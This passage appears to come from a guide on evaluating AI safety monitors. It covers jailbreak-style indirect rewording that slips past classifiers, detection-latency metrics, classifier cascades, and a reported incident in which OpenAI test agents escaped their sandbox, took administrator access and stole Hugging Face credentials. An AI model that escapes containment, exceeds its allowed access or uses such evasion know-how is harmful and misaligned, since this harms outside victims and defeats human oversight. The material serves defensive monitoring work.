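Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a milder one. Two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests, and both judged at least one answer harmful in 297 of these 344 cases.

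Seven monitors then scored the same requests. Four were classifiers that read only the text, two were probes on Gemma's activations, and the seventh, Latent Guard, compared activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. A request counted as a leak if the model answered it and the monitor did not flag it. The last column shows the leaks after Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1 per cent of the prompts in another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

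| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged, among those the model refused | Indirect requests flagged, among those it answered | Leaks out of 344, WildChat threshold | Leaks out of 344, LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 | 330 |
| Probe that weights tokens | 71% | 22% | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 | 283 |
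| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 | 330 |

Every monitor was better at catching requests that the model refused anyway, so the overall detection rate can mislead the email service. Suppose the assistant refuses 70 of the day's 100 attacks and carries out the other 30. If the monitor flags 55 of the refused attacks and 5 of the others, its detection rate is 60 per cent, but it catches only 17 per cent of the attacks that would succeed.

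The thresholds set on WildChat also exceeded the 1 per cent limit on the second collection, flagging 2.0 to 3.6 per cent of the harmless LMSYS prompts. At those rates, the email service would have 20,000 to 36,000 false flags a day instead of 10,000. Correcting the thresholds brought false flags back within the limit but increased the leaks for every monitor.

A looser threshold reduced leaks but did not remove the pattern. Even when the four text classifiers flagged about 10 per cent of harmless prompts, they missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. The email service would need a stricter threshold. When the monitors flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts, still about twice what the service's reviewers can handle, they missed between 298 and all 344 requests.

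Combining monitors gave little or no benefit over a single monitor at the same false-flag rate. The best pair, with each monitor at its own 1 per cent threshold, reduced leaks to 108, but together they flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone allowed 116 leaks. When Karne limited each pair to 1 per cent in total, no pair that flagged a request when either monitor did was better than the best single monitor. In most pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

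Karne attributes the overlap to a shortcut shared by the model and the monitors, which both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations along the direction that separates blunt requests from indirect ones, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100 per cent of the indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 26 per cent. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

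Retraining worked better than combining monitors. After training on all three versions of 450 harmful requests, Qwen3Guard flagged 98 per cent of a separate set of indirect harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24 per cent. But it also flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding three versions of harmless requests to the training reduced this to 1.1 per cent, and the monitor still caught 89 per cent of the indirect harmful requests. It also still flagged about 9 per cent of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

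The main comparison could be misleading if the model answered only the mildest requests, because monitors might reasonably give those lower scores. That is less likely because the pattern held in all eight categories of harm when Karne combined the text classifiers. The pattern also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B. However, all the requests were single messages in English, and counting a request as answered if the model complied once in eight attempts makes the model look more compliant than it would be in a single attempt. No attacker was trying to defeat the monitors, so a deliberate effort could produce more leaks.

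### A test plan for the operator

These results suggest testing a monitor by making attacks smaller until it misses them. The operator should run the tests on recorded traffic in a separate copy of the system, so that the attacks don't reach customers.

The first step is to freeze the monitor and repeat the earlier check of its false-positive rate on harmless traffic from a different month or group of customers. Any rule that counts flags by account needs the same check. Without these checks, poor calibration can make the monitor look better than it is, as it did with MTK.

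**2. The test should insert attacks at realistic rates.** For the email service, that is 100 attacks per million requests. A monitor that judges each request separately gives an attack the same score regardless of the surrounding traffic, so its detection rate can be measured with a simpler test. A monitor that pools evidence across requests needs to be tested on the full mixture of attacks and harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues inserted the same set of attacks into five different samples of harmless traffic, which helps show how much a result depends on the sample.

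**3. Varying the attack's size and pace.** The operator should vary the number of attacks a day, the number of accounts that share them and how quickly they increase, one at a time. The tests should include sudden, gradual and cyclical changes, each from several starting times, because an attack that begins during the Monday rush may be harder to detect than one that begins on Sunday night. For harmful requests, the wording should also range from blunt to indirect.

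**4. Running the protected model too** lets the operator report the detection rate separately for attacks that the model refuses and those that it carries out. Karne's study needed eight answers per request and an automatic judge, which is practical for a few hundred test cases.

**5. Misses and lucky alarms.** Brown and colleagues gave each missed attack a delay equal to its full length, so that misses count towards the average. This understates the harm when an attack has run to completion, so the operator should also report the share of attacks detected within a fixed time. Each run also needs a matching run without the attack. A monitor with a γ of one year raises a false alarm in about 8 per cent of months, so it would appear to detect about 8 per cent of month-long attacks by chance alone.

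**6. The testers should know the monitor's signals, thresholds and update schedule.** They should also have enough time to try again after a failure. The strongest detector Carlini and Wagner tested looked fairly robust until their second attempt. In the test by Brown and colleagues, a team with full knowledge of the pooled monitor spent two months trying to defeat it, which led to improvements. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. After each repair, the testers should repeat the earlier attacks and try new ones.

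**7. Report the smallest change detected within a stated time.** An average over all attacks hides the boundary that an attacker would look for. For the email service's CUSUM, with a design shift of one standard deviation and a γ of one year, Siegmund's formula gives these predictions:

| Mean delay of at most | Smallest shift in standard deviations | Extra attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.78 | 170 |
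| 1 week | 0.37 | 81 |
| 1 month | 0.21 | 46 |

A test may give worse figures because real traffic is seasonal and its readings depend on one another. The report should also replace the mean detection time with a detection rate, such as 95 per cent within a week, because a mean of one week allows some attacks to run for much longer. To support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to detect the attack within a week in all 59 of 59 independent runs. If it missed one, the test would need 93 runs.

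## Measure latency in tests and in real incidents

A detection rate such as 95 per cent within a week depends on when the week is counted from, and many attack datasets do not record that moment. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, attribute this to the way researchers usually compress network traffic into flows, in which one data point describes a whole session between two machines. A detector that works on flows can't classify a session until it closes, and by then the attacker may have finished.

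The paper is the journal version of the study, described earlier, of an embedded transport system. It covers that system, which runs on board trains, and two industrial systems: Arancino, a circuit board for monitoring equipment, and a network of sensors in an industrial plant.

### From the start of an attack to the first flag

The test procedure requires recordings in which normal operation comes before each attack:

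1. Label the start of each attack. This is the moment the tester launches it, even if nothing unusual appears in the data until later.
2. Fix the false-positive rate, for example at 1 per cent of normal data points, and find the threshold that produces it.
3. Play the recording in its original order and note the first flag after the start. The latency is the time between the two.
4. If there is no flag, note how long the recording continued.
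5. Repeat at other false-positive rates. Plot the latency against the rate, along with the share of attacks detected.

An operator without such recordings can make them. For the sensor network, Puccetti and Ceccarelli cut attack sequences out of one recording and inserted them into normal traffic from another, keeping the original timing within each attack. In the test data, attacks were one to five minutes apart. This method leaves out any effect of an attack on the surrounding traffic, such as a flood of messages slowing other connections.

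Starting from a target latency and working back to a false-positive rate can lead to more false alarms than necessary. Suppose an attack scores 0.3 after one minute and 0.2 after three. An operator who wants detection within three minutes might set the threshold at 0.2. Either 0.2 or 0.3 would flag the attack after one minute, but 0.3 would raise fewer false alarms.

For any single attack, a lower threshold can only add flags, so the first flag can't come later, but the average latency across attacks can still rise. In the first version of their study, Puccetti and Ceccarelli found that the average sometimes jumped as they allowed more false positives. The looser threshold had caught additional attacks late, which raised the average.

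### Attacks that the monitor misses

Averaging latency over detected attacks therefore makes a monitor look faster if it misses the attacks that are slow to detect. On the railway system, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Isolation Forest, a method that needs no labelled attacks, was the fastest of five detectors. Its average latency was 2.2 seconds, but it detected only 18 per cent of attack sequences. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, averaged 6.8 seconds and detected 50 per cent.

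The results for one type of attack, a flood of traffic lasting about 61 seconds, show how much missed attacks matter. LSTMCD is a neural network that processes readings in order. The last row is XGBoost with extra inputs that summarise each ten-second interval. The final column is an approximate calculation that counts each missed attack as 61 seconds.

| Detector | Floods detected | Mean latency, detected floods only | Mean latency, misses counted as 61 seconds |
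|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 74% | 2.6 s | 18 s |
| LSTMCD | 78% | 6.0 s | 18 s |
| XGBoost | 69% | 12.9 s | 28 s |
| XGBoost with ten-second summaries | 90% | 15.7 s | 20 s |

The extra inputs made XGBoost slower when only detected floods were counted, but faster when missed floods were included. Isolation Forest also no longer leads LSTMCD once the misses are counted.

The journal version uses the same rule for its graphs. The rule removes the jumps in the average but makes the average depend on how long the attacks last. A missed attack is better treated as censored, meaning the operator knows only that its latency exceeds the observation time.

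In the following invented test, the email service runs ten attacks against each of two monitors and watches each attack for a week (168 hours).

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to detection | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 20, 30, 48, 72 |
| Missed | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Mean of detected attacks | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Time to detect half of all attacks (median) | more than 168 hours | 5 hours |
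| Time to detect 90% of all attacks | more than 168 hours | 72 hours |

Monitor B detects every attack that A detects, just as quickly, and five more, yet its mean latency over detected attacks is ten times longer. Counting misses as 168 hours gives means of 102 hours for A and 35 for B. If the test had run for two weeks with no further flags, those means would be 202 and 52 hours, although neither monitor had changed. B's median and 90th percentile would still be 5 and 72 hours, and A's would change only from "more than 168 hours" to "more than 336 hours". A report should therefore give the miss rate, the median and at least one upper percentile, all calculated over every attack.

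If the observation times differ, the operator can estimate the detection rate with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. Each time the monitor detects an attack, the method multiplies the undetected share by the fraction of attacks under observation that remain undetected. Suppose a monitor detects two of ten attacks after an hour, which leaves 80 per cent undetected. The testers stop three of the other runs at six hours, and the monitor detects one of the remaining five attacks at ten hours. The undetected share is 80 per cent × 4/5, or 64 per cent, so the estimated detection rate at ten hours is 36 per cent. Counting the three stopped runs as misses would give 30 per cent, and leaving them out would give 43 per cent.

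This works only if the stopped runs resemble the others. A run that ends because the tester needs the machine can count as censored, but one that ends because the attacker has reached the goal should count as a failure, since no later flag could have prevented the harm.

### Latency in the two industrial systems

A method that flags more data points can still take longer to detect an attack. On the sensor network, XGBoost flagged 24 per cent of the data points in one kind of flooding attack, while a related method, Extremely Randomized Trees, flagged 66 per cent. But XGBoost detected every attack sequence, after an average of 1.1 seconds, while Extremely Randomized Trees missed about a fifth of the sequences and took 9.3 seconds to detect the rest.

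XGBoost lost its advantage when Puccetti and Ceccarelli allowed only 0.5 per cent false positives across all attacks on the network. It detected nothing, while Extremely Randomized Trees still detected 72 per cent of sequences. The email service can tolerate only 0.045 per cent, so even this comparison does not show which detector it should choose. The plot has to include the false-positive rate at which the monitor will run.

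Puccetti and Ceccarelli studied faults rather than attacks on the Arancino device, and assumed that the device would fail five seconds after a fault began. XGBoost detected 79 per cent of the faults, after an average of half a second. With such a deadline, the most useful figure is the share of faults detected within five seconds, which the average does not provide. Puccetti and Ceccarelli had also repeated each abnormal reading three times to make the faults easier to detect, and then spaced the readings one second apart, so the reported times do not correspond to time on the real device.

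Latency is easier to interpret when the operator converts it into the harm done before detection. One attack on the railway system scanned 1,000 network ports at about 30 a second to find out what software was running. XGBoost detected it after ten seconds, by which time the attacker had scanned about 300 ports. LSTMCD detected it after 1.2 seconds and 37 ports. XGBoost was faster on a different flooding attack from the one above, flagging it after about 420 packets, compared with 42,600 for LSTMCD. An overall average latency would hide both differences.

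### Flags inside and outside the harm window

When an assistant acts in steps, a flag can come too early as well as too late. The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 therefore measures whether the first flag falls in the harm window, the period described earlier in which detection is useful.

It contains about 6,200 simulated conversations. In 1,165 of them, a user splits a task into smaller requests, and about half of these tasks are harmful. Another 582 mix harmless requests into the harmful ones, and 2,828 involve prompt injection. The remaining 1,644 repeat the start of a harmful conversation but end with the assistant refusing. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on them all.

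In the phishing example from the first section, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag before message 25 is early, one from 25 to 68 is timed, and one after 68 is late. If the monitor never flags the conversation, it misses the attack. The interval score is the share of harmful conversations with a timed first flag, under the benchmark's 10 per cent limit on false positives. A monitor that flags message 20 and then message 30 gets no credit, because only the first flag counts.

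The table gives results for four monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model. Recall here counts a flag at any point in the conversation.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: recall | Split tasks: interval score | Injection: AUC | Injection: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 | 0.624 |
| The whole conversation, all content | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 | No threshold met the 10% limit |
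| The assistant's action, in the context of the conversation | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.949 |
| Quotations that a first model selects from the conversation | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.900 |

On split tasks, the monitor with the highest AUC had the lowest interval score of the four. This can happen because AUC does not depend on where in the conversation the high score occurs. Suppose a conversation scores 7 at message 14, for drafting the phishing email, and 9 at message 25, for committing to send it, while harmless conversations never score above 5. The scores separate the two kinds of conversation perfectly, but a threshold of 6 produces a flag at message 14, which is early. A threshold of 8 moves the flag to message 25 but misses any attack that never scores above 7.

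Almost all the badly timed flags on split tasks were early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened in the conversation. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring rule. The monitor that judged all content often flagged the user's message just before the assistant's first harmful commitment, and once this was adjusted for, it performed about as well as the one that judged actions. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the scores of the five monitors shown by 0.14 to 0.27 without changing their ranking.

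An early flag may still be useful. If the email service sends flags to a reviewer who can watch the rest of the conversation, a warning at message 20 is better than one at message 60. But the same early flag does harm if the service blocks the conversation automatically, and achieves nothing if the reviewer finds nothing wrong and closes the case. The shares of early, timed, late and missed flags are therefore more informative than the interval score alone.

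Some monitors seem to respond more to talk of harm than to harmful acts. When the assistant refused at the point where it would otherwise have made its first harmful commitment, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations on most models. The monitor that judged all content usually scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10.

The interval scores are probably somewhat high, because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold using the test conversations. Choosing it on separate data lowered Gemma's scores on split tasks by about 0.12 on average. The start of the window is also uncertain for these tasks. Language models labelled it, and in a check of 40 conversations, two models chose the same message only 67.5 per cent of the time. Gemma wrote all the simulated conversations, so real ones may be harder or easier to time.

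### The Hugging Face intrusion on two clocks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them solve the test problems.

Either company could have detected this, so there are two latencies to measure. The table applies the six timestamps to both, based mainly on the technical report OpenAI published in August. All times are in UTC.

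| Event | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI, the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The attack starts | 11 July, 04:38: a server discloses internal credentials | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet from the rebuilt test environment |
| Evidence becomes visible | 11 July, 04:38 at the earliest | 8 July, 00:06 at the earliest |
| A monitor flags it | Not clear: between 11 and 16 July | 19 July, 12:03, because of other activity |
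| People recognise an attack | By 16 July | 19 July |
| The source is known | 20 July | 20 July |
| Containment | 13 July: the intrusion ends | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin to stop the test runs |

Hugging Face's detection latency is uncertain because the public accounts disagree. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The intrusion ended on 13 July, so this would put detection at about 11 July. Both accounts could be right if a monitor raised a signal on Saturday and people recognised its importance on Monday. Hugging Face later promised that serious signals would page someone within minutes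 on any day, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The length of the attack is clearer. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. That matches the 58 hours between the first disclosure of credentials and the last recovered action, at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives four and a half days because the reconstruction includes earlier actions from 9 July onwards. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also corrected the duration after publication, so citations of the duration should note which version they use.

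OpenAI's latency was much longer. Its alert came on 19 July, 11.5 days after the agents accessed the internet on 8 July and 8.3 days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's credentials. By then the intrusion had been over for almost six days. OpenAI's security software raised the alert after detecting unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI therefore has no recorded flag for the intrusion itself, only for a related event that led to its discovery.

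### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

A lower threshold might not have helped much, because people at OpenAI had received several warnings before the intrusion. Agents first reached the internet through an internal software server on 26 May, and an internal team observed some of this unauthorised access around that time. Measured from 26 May, the latency to the July alert was about 54 days, but the latency to the first human observation was close to zero.

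On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server. A monitor alerted staff to suspicious network activity the next day. The staff on call linked it to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. They recognised the full compromise on 5 July, nine days after it began, while trying to restore the server, which had failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI then blocked the known routes and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

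In the June compromise, the alert came at most 28 hours after the attack, and most of the delay came after the alert. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' improvised message board or how important the agents' communication was. It also acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Even after the alert on 19 July, staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the underlying machines. An operator who measured only the time to the first flag would leave out the period when this damage occurred.

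OpenAI also states that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. That may be true, but they were not running during the test. A check done afterward on a known attack also gives little information about how many false alarms the safeguards would have raised during other hacking tests.

### How the dates compare

Reuters published its account before OpenAI released its technical report. The account, which ran in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, dates the first escape attempt to around 9 July, the intrusion to 11 to 13 July and the companies' first contact about it to around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that there were "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

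OpenAI gives the same dates for the intrusion. Its report describes an agent escaping on 9 July by getting around the network controls, but other agents had reached the internet the day before and in May. The companies first spoke on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data were affected. On 20 July they discussed the evidence of OpenAI's involvement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the first contact under 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report.

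Nearly all the evidence on OpenAI's delay comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the server failure and the days when OpenAI discovered what had happened. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

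### Two incidents with different gaps

OpenAI's agents also reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health-insurance programme mainly for people over 65, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, so the delay was between 44 and 74 days. Even 44 days is several times longer than the delay for Hugging Face. We can't tell from these dates alone whether a monitor missed the access or people overlooked a flag.

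In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for the next ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. Its disclosure doesn't include the date the campaign began, so the time to detection can't be calculated from it. The ten days measure the response, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 11.5 days, which end at the first alert.

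### Attacks missing from the record

Public cases don't give a reliable estimate of typical latency, because an attack that nobody has detected has no recorded latency. In a test, the operator knows how many attacks the monitor missed and can treat them as censored observations, but in live traffic the number of missed attacks is unknown.

Recent records are biased towards fast detections. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI's list of known incidents would have included the intrusion at Hugging Face but not the Medicare access, which had happened three weeks earlier. Suppose half of all attacks take one week to detect and half take a year. If attacks began six months ago and have continued at a steady rate, every attack detected so far took one week to detect, even though the true average is more than six months.

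Selective disclosure also skews the public record. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion independently and published its account before OpenAI knew of its own role. A developer that detects an attack with no outside victim may never publish it, so the record probably leaves out some quick detections as well. The size and even the direction of the overall bias are therefore uncertain.

The email service can estimate how many attacks its monitor misses by comparing the monitor's detections with customer reports. Suppose the monitor finds 50 attacks on one day and customers report 20, with 10 attacks on both lists. The monitor caught half of the attacks that customers reported. If it also caught half of those they didn't report, there were about 100 attacks in total, and the monitor missed about 50.

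This assumes that the two sources are independent. If customers mostly report blatant attacks, which the monitor also tends to catch, the overlap might be 16 instead of 10. The estimate would then fall to about 63, and the service would overlook more than a third of the attacks. Planting test attacks in live traffic avoids this problem because the service knows how many it planted, but the measured latency applies only to similar attacks.

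## Shorten the time to detection

The email incident described earlier lasted 98 hours, from the first malicious message to containment. A delay budget splits this total into the time spent collecting data, computing a score, gathering enough evidence for a flag, reviewing the flag and responding.

| Part | Time in the email incident | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Collection: the monitor has no evidence to score | 29 h | 30% |
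| Scoring | under a second | 0% |
| Accumulation: the score is still below the threshold | 4 min | 0.1% |
| Review: the flag waits for someone to recognise an attack | 20 h 26 min | 21% |
| Response: the team finds the source and contains the attack | 48 h 30 min | 49% |

A lower threshold could save at most four minutes. Scanning incoming mail for hidden text could save most of the first 29 hours, and letting reviewers block a sender immediately could save much of the last 48 hours.

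To find the largest part of the delay, the operator can record the time of each step in every test attack and real incident, then compare the average length of each part. These averages add up to the average total delay, which is not generally true of medians. For example, much of OpenAI's delay before the Hugging Face intrusion was in responding, because the company failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

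### Batches and samples

Suppose the email service scores its logs in a batch job every 24 hours. An attack can occur at any point between two runs, so the average delay before the monitor scores it is 12 hours. An hourly job reduces the average delay to 30 minutes. It scores the same number of requests in total, so it should need little extra computing, but the operator has to make sure late records go into the next run.

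Sampling also adds delay. If the service scores a random 10 per cent of requests and the monitor detects half of the attacks it scores, each attack request has a 5 per cent chance of a flag. If detections are independent, the earlier formula for the average number of attack requests up to the first flag gives:

1 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20

One attacker in 20 would send more than 58 requests. Scoring every request would reduce the average to two requests. If that costs too much, a cheaper monitor that scores everything but detects only 30 per cent of attacks would catch an attacker in an average of 3.3 requests.

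Detection also depends on how the operator draws the sample. If the service scored every request from a fixed 10 per cent of accounts, it would catch attackers in that group quickly but never catch attackers in the other 90 per cent.

### The review queue

The simplest model of a review queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, assumes that alerts arrive at random and that the review team works through them one at a time, around the clock, with varying review times. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is then:

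1 / (alerts the team can handle per day − alerts arriving per day)

| Alerts arriving per day | Average time with a capacity of 500 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 14 minutes |
| 450 | 29 minutes |
| 475 | 58 minutes |
| 495 | 4.8 hours |
| 500 or more | The backlog grows without limit |

A stricter threshold would shorten the delay in this example. The threshold calculated earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.045 per cent, produces exactly 500 flags a day and leaves reviewers no spare capacity. A rate of 0.04 per cent would cut the total to about 450. Judging by the invented detection rates used earlier, it would miss one or two more of the 100 daily attacks, but those it flagged would reach a reviewer within half an hour on average.

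The operator can also change the order of review. Suppose 495 alerts arrive each day and the team reviews the most suspicious tenth first. In the same model, those alerts take an average of six minutes, while the others take 5.3 hours instead of 4.8. This helps only if the most suspicious alerts are also the most urgent.

Real queues are usually slower than the formula predicts because alerts come in bursts. Office hours add even more delay. If reviewers work eight hours a day, an alert that arrives outside those hours waits an average of eight hours for the next shift, even when the queue is empty.

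### Scoring while the model writes

A monitor that waits for a complete answer can't stop harmful text from reaching a user who reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models, therefore scored the answer token by token. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, the classifiers stopped the answer as soon as the score crossed a threshold.

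That output classifier scored the answer without considering the user's prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers exploited this by getting the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless by itself. The paper replaces the output classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model generates them.

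They also trained a probe that produces a score at every token. One token with an unusually high score could then stop a harmless answer, so they averaged scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average afterwards. The averaging may delay a flag by a few tokens, but it prevents many false ones.

Training such a probe is harder than training one for complete answers. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, but its label applies to the whole text. With ordinary training, the probe would give that paragraph a middling score. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores from the probe, so the harmless opening had little effect.

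### A cheap monitor before a costly one

Running a large classifier on every token is expensive. With a cascade, like the one for Gemini described earlier, the cost falls to:

cost per request = cost of the cheap monitor + share escalated × cost of the costly monitor

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap monitor cost about a third as much as the costly one and escalated about 10 per cent of traffic. Each request therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times as much as with the costly monitor alone. Their final version replaced the cheap language model with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and escalated 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055. That agrees with the eightfold saving they report over the first cascade. *Exstill* gives a similar share, about 8 per cent, for the Gemini cascade.

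For escalated cases, the final version combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the more compute-intensive classifier's score, weighted 0.45. The table compares it with three earlier systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

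| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs about 1 per cent as much computing as the model itself, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original classifiers, and that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The improvement in refusals is smaller against a later version of the original design, which refused only 0.073 per cent according to the paper's table. Both intermediate systems in the table refused fewer harmless queries than the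 final one.

The 0.05 per cent comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts every refusal, including any correct ones. The same rate would mean 500 refusals a day at the email service. Even if those included all 100 attacks, the other 400 would affect harmless requests.

The evidence on detection is less clear. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. A system no better than the oldest one in the table would get a result at least this favourable by chance about one time in seven. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack that worked on all eight questions against either the final system or the previous cascade. However, experts outside the programme did find one against the previous cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

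In another test, on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it at any point in the answer, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. A flag near the end could come after the user has read most of the harmful text. All the researchers work at Anthropic.

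A cascade also can't catch an attack that the first stage lets through. To address this, OpenAI's monitoring system for its own agents takes a random 5 per cent of the traffic that its probes don't flag and sends it to the next stage, where a language model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. Each attack found in that sample represents about 20 that the probes missed, so OpenAI can estimate the miss rate. Two further stages investigate suspicious cases in more depth, and the last can compare an agent's transcript with network records before alerting a person.

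NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends all traffic from its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents straight to the reviewing model, skipping the probes. That model runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, so a long turn delays the check. OpenAI is moving towards running the check at least every 30 minutes.

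### Short windows, long windows and shared evidence

The email service could count flags every hour and every week to catch both sudden and lasting changes. With 500 flags a day and one false alarm a year across both counts, about 20 extra flags in an hour would trigger the hourly alarm. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, that means 40 extra attacks in that hour. The weekly alarm would take about 140 extra flags, or 40 extra attacks a day for a week.

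It makes sense to run both windows because they cover different attacks, but each then needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. These figures hold if flags arrive independently and the operator has already corrected for busy and quiet hours.

Pooling evidence across accounts can save more time. Suppose an attacker uses 20 accounts, each sending one attack an hour, and each attack has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged, as in the sampling example. If the operator treats the accounts separately, it takes an average of 20 hours to flag each one and about 70 hours to flag them all. If the operator links accounts that send similar messages, the first flag comes after about an hour, and reviewers can trace all 20 accounts from it.

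To do this, the service has to keep histories for longer and compare messages from different customers, which may raise privacy objections. Harmless accounts can also end up in the group, so reviewers should check each account before suspending it.

### Monitors that fail silently

Leong's tests of safety classifiers also included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models used as monitors. These models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning counts towards the limit on the answer's length. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the three returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Leong found that the reasoning used up the limit and the software treated the empty answer as a default score, which makes every request look safe if the default is low.

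A moderately higher limit could be more misleading. For o3, half of the harmless prompts received a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes needed 117 tokens to reach the same proportion. At a limit of 80, most harmless prompts would therefore receive a score, but most of the attacks would not. Leong measured this gap only for o3 and did not separate the effects of harmful content, prompt length and suffix. Still, an operator should test the limit on long attack prompts as well as ordinary ones.

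The software should record **missing scores** as their own category and never convert an empty answer into a number. It can retry with a higher limit and, if that fails, send the request to another monitor or hold it. The operator should track the share of missing scores separately for harmless traffic and test attacks, and raise an alarm if either share rises.

**Silence** should also raise an alarm. If flags are independent, a monitor that averages 20 an hour has about a 2 in a billion chance of producing none in an hour. A monitor that averages one a day still has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of producing none in a week, so silence would be a slow way to detect that it had failed.

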